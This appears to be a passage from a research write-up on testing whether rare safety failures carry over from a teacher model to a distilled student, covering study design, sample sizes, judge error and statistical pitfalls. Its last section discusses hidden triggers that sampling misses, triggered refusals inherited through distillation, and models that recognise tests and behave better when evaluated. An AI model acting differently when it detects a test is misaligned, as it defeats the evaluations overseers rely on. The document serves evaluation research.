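| Model | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| Teacher | Which failures the student could have inherited |
| Distilled student | What needs explaining |
| Untrained student, meaning the same model before distillation | Which failures were already there |
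| Student of a clean teacher, with the same base model, prompts and training method | Which failures come from distillation itself |
| Student with a different base model, trained by the same teacher | Whether the transfer needs a shared starting point |

The student with a different base model also needs its own untrained version for comparison, which brings the total to six models. Each kind of student should have several training runs, since results can vary between runs as widely as they did for Dang and colleagues' agents.

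Tang and Yen used most of this design to study harm avoidance. They also trained a teacher on scenarios that were unrelated to safety but had the same format as the other teachers' scenarios. Its harm avoidance didn't differ significantly from the untrained model's, so the training format didn't cause the change in the other teachers.

Researchers who planted the flaw can easily get a clean teacher by using the model from before they planted it. If the flaw arose by itself, the developer would have to remove it with further training, which will probably change other things too. Another option is to distill from several teachers with different failure rates and check whether the students' failure rates vary with their teachers', as in the experiments with random formatting errors.

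The prompts should include requests like those in the training data, rewordings of them, and unrelated tasks such as answering honestly under pressure or choosing between a goal and someone's safety. Rewording a request can greatly change how often a model answers harmfully. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each harmful request. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated rate of harmful answers was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst paraphrase. In direct sampling, with 100 samples per prompt, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 11% of the original requests and to 61% of their worst paraphrases.

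Developers should also sample at the temperature they plan to use in deployment. Miller warns that lowering the temperature to reduce noise changes the behavior being measured.

### What each outcome predicts

The four outcomes leave different patterns. In this table, the correlation compares the teacher's and student's failure rates prompt by prompt:

| Outcome | Student's average failure rate | Correlation with the teacher | Failures on unrelated prompts | Student of a clean teacher |
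|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies only typical behavior | Near zero where the teacher usually behaves well | Low, except where failure is the teacher's typical behavior | No increase | About as safe |
| Copies failure rates too | Close to the teacher's | High | No increase, unless training covered such prompts | Fails less |
| Acquires a disposition | Higher or lower than the teacher's | Moderate | Shift in the teacher's direction | Shows no such shift |
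| Fails in its own ways | Any level | No higher than for a clean teacher's student | Possible | Fails about as often |

No single column is enough. A student with failures of its own can match its teacher's average rate by chance, and a disposition can leave ordinary refusal rates unchanged, as it did for Tang and Yen's harm-accepting teacher.

A positive correlation doesn't prove inheritance either. Miller expects scores to correlate even between unrelated models, because some questions are harder than others for every model. Some harmful requests are likewise harder for any model to recognize. The developer should therefore check whether the teacher's failures match the student's more closely than they match those of the untrained student or the clean teacher's student.

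A low correlation can be misleading too. Suppose a teacher fails 9% of the time on each of ten prompts and 0.01% of the time on each of 990 others, for an average of 0.1%. Even if a student has exactly the same rate as the teacher on every prompt, the expected correlation is only about 0.08 with one sample per prompt, because chance determines most of the observed failures. With 47 samples per prompt, it is about 0.80. If the teacher instead fails at exactly 0.1% on every prompt, as in the running example, the correlation will be around zero even if the student copies that rate exactly, because the rate doesn't vary between prompts.

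### How many samples the comparison needs

Miller gives a formula for the number of prompts $n$ needed to detect a difference $\delta$ between two models' average scores:

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\left(\omega^2 + \sigma_A^2/K + \sigma_B^2/K\right)}{\delta^2}$$

The number 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so the test detects a real difference of this size four times in five. $K$ is the number of samples per prompt. The two $\sigma^2$ terms measure how much each model's responses to the same prompt vary from sample to sample, and $\omega^2$ measures how much the true difference between the models varies from prompt to prompt.

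For a teacher that fails at 0.1% on every prompt and a student that fails at 0.05%, $\omega^2$ is zero and each $\sigma^2$ is $r(1-r)$. The total number of samples per model is then

$$nK = \frac{2.80^2 \times (0.000999 + 0.000500)}{0.0005^2} \approx 47{,}000$$

The developer could sample 47,000 prompts once each or 1,000 prompts 47 times each. Either way, they should expect about 47 failures from the teacher and 23 or 24 from the student. Distinguishing a 1% failure rate from a 0.5% rate takes about 4,700 samples per model, while distinguishing 0.01% from 0.005% takes about 470,000.

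Sampling the same prompt repeatedly doesn't help when failures are consistent. If the teacher fails every time on one prompt in 1,000 and the student fails every time on half of those prompts, the $\sigma^2$ terms are zero and only $\omega^2$ remains. The developer then needs about 15,700 different prompts, or 47,000 if they don't compare the models on the same prompts.

Finding no difference between two rates doesn't show that they are equal. If teacher and student each fail 47 times in 47,000 samples, the student's true rate could be anywhere from two-thirds to one and a half times the teacher's. Small differences between the students take far more samples to detect. For instance, if the distilled student fails at 0.40% and the clean teacher's student at 0.38%, the teacher's flaw explains almost none of the distilled student's failures, but telling the two rates apart would take about 1.5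 million samples from each student.

Testing six models once takes 282,000 samples. Training each of the three distilled students three times, and testing every run, brings the total to 564,000. Six models make fifteen pairs, so a 5% chance of a false alarm on each pair would produce spurious differences fairly often. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, includes standard corrections for this.

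### Scoring the teacher's recorded failures

A developer can test the student with less compute by measuring the probability it assigns to failures the teacher has already produced, without generating new text from the student. This takes one pass through the student per response, so 50 recorded failures need 50 passes instead of 47,000 sampled answers.

If the teacher's failures came from $N$ random samples, the calculation also gives a rate. It is Angell and colleagues' estimator with the teacher in the role of the less safe version:

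$$\text{estimated student rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{recorded failures}} \frac{q(y)}{p(y)}$$

where $p$ is the teacher's probability and $q$ the student's. If the teacher failed 50 times in 50,000 samples and the student gives each of those responses half the teacher's probability, the estimate is 0.05%.

Long responses make this estimate unreliable, because small mismatches in wording multiply over hundreds of tokens and one or two responses can dominate the sum. A student may also have copied a behavior without copying the teacher's phrasing, as Mansurov and colleagues' students did. Scoring only the opening tokens, where a response often starts to comply or refuse, reduces both problems.

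The developer also needs a baseline for the scores. LeBrun and colleagues found that students underestimate their teacher's rare outputs in general, so a low score for a rare failure doesn't show that distillation removed failures in particular. Suitable baselines would be the student's scores for harmless teacher responses of similar length and probability, and the untrained student's scores for the same failures.

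This test can't find failures that the student didn't inherit from the teacher. For example, a student might reproduce half of the teacher's compliance, a rate of 0.05%, but also invent false safety instructions in 1% of its answers, which the teacher does once in a billion answers. The teacher's recorded failures would almost certainly include no invented instructions, so the test would estimate the student's failure rate at about 0.05% when the true rate is 1.05%. This is why LeBrun and colleagues also had to score damaged sentences and random strings.

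Reversing the test partly fills this gap. The developer samples failures from the student and computes how likely the teacher was to produce each one. If the teacher would practically never have written them, the student probably didn't copy them directly. But the developer needs enough samples to find the student's failures, and access to the teacher's probabilities, which developers of proprietary models often don't provide.

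### When the judge errs more often than the model

At these sample sizes a model usually has to decide which responses are failures, and its errors can exceed the rate it is supposed to measure. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the standard relation. If the judge catches a share $s$ of real failures and wrongly flags a share $f$ of safe responses, then

$$\text{measured rate} = s\,r + f\,(1-r)$$

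If the teacher's true failure rate is 0.1%, a judge that catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 0.1% of safe responses gives a measured rate of 0.19%. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) points out that about half of the flagged items are then false alarms. The student with a true rate of 0.05% would have a measured rate of 0.145%, so it would seem to fail about three-quarters as often as its teacher instead of half as often. Detecting the difference would take about 130,000 samples per model, compared with 47,000 with a perfect judge.

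Solving the equation for $r$ requires knowing the false-alarm rate $f$ precisely, which is as hard to measure as the rate of a rare failure. A judge that raises no false alarms on 3,000 safe responses might still have a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. Having people reread every flagged response is more practical. In this example, they would reread about 90 responses for the teacher and 70 for the student.

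Rereading doesn't recover the failures the judge missed. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that caught only about a fifth of the kinds of defect in a set of customer-service conversations. If such a judge flags 10% of responses, the true rate could be from 29% to 56%, depending on how many false alarms it raises. If it flags none, no formula can put an upper limit on the true rate, and someone has to read a sample of the responses it passed.

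Judge errors can also look like inheritance. If the judge mistakes refusals for failures on certain prompts, perhaps because a refusal has to repeat part of the request, the teacher and student will both seem to fail on those prompts. Their measured failures will then be highly correlated even though neither model has failed.

### Hidden triggers and recognized tests

Repeated sampling finds rare responses to the test prompts, but it doesn't find a trigger that none of them contains. If one user prompt in a million contains the cue, a random set of 47,000 has a 95% chance of including none. Jones and colleagues' forecast won't detect such a failure either, since the scores of ordinary prompts contain no sign of it. This matters because triggered refusals passed to students in some logit distillation experiments even when the training data was ordinary. Testers can add a cue they suspect to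 the prompts, and paraphrases may hit a few accidental triggers, but neither method covers a cue that nobody has thought of.

Models may also behave differently because they recognize a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to tell 413 test transcripts from 333 taken from real use. Given one of each, a model would rank the test as more test-like between 76% and 89% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Safety benchmarks were easy to spot. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro labeled conversations from StrongREJECT, the source of Angell and colleagues' requests, as tests at least 90% of the time.

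A model that can recognize a test when asked may not do so unprompted or act on it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites conflicting results. In one experiment, adding or removing reasoning about being tested changed how often a model took covert actions, while in another, such changes had at most small effects on open-weight models' answers. Still, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognize the test.

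The main danger in comparing teacher and student is that they may differ in their ability to detect a test, which tends to grow with model size. A large teacher might detect the test and behave well, while its small student doesn't and behaves as the teacher would with real users. The developer would then wrongly conclude that the student had developed its own failures rather than inherited them. Prompts taken from real use reduce this risk. Researchers have also adjusted the internal activity of one specially trained model so that it acted during a test as it would in deployment, but doing this for both models requires access to the teacher's internals.
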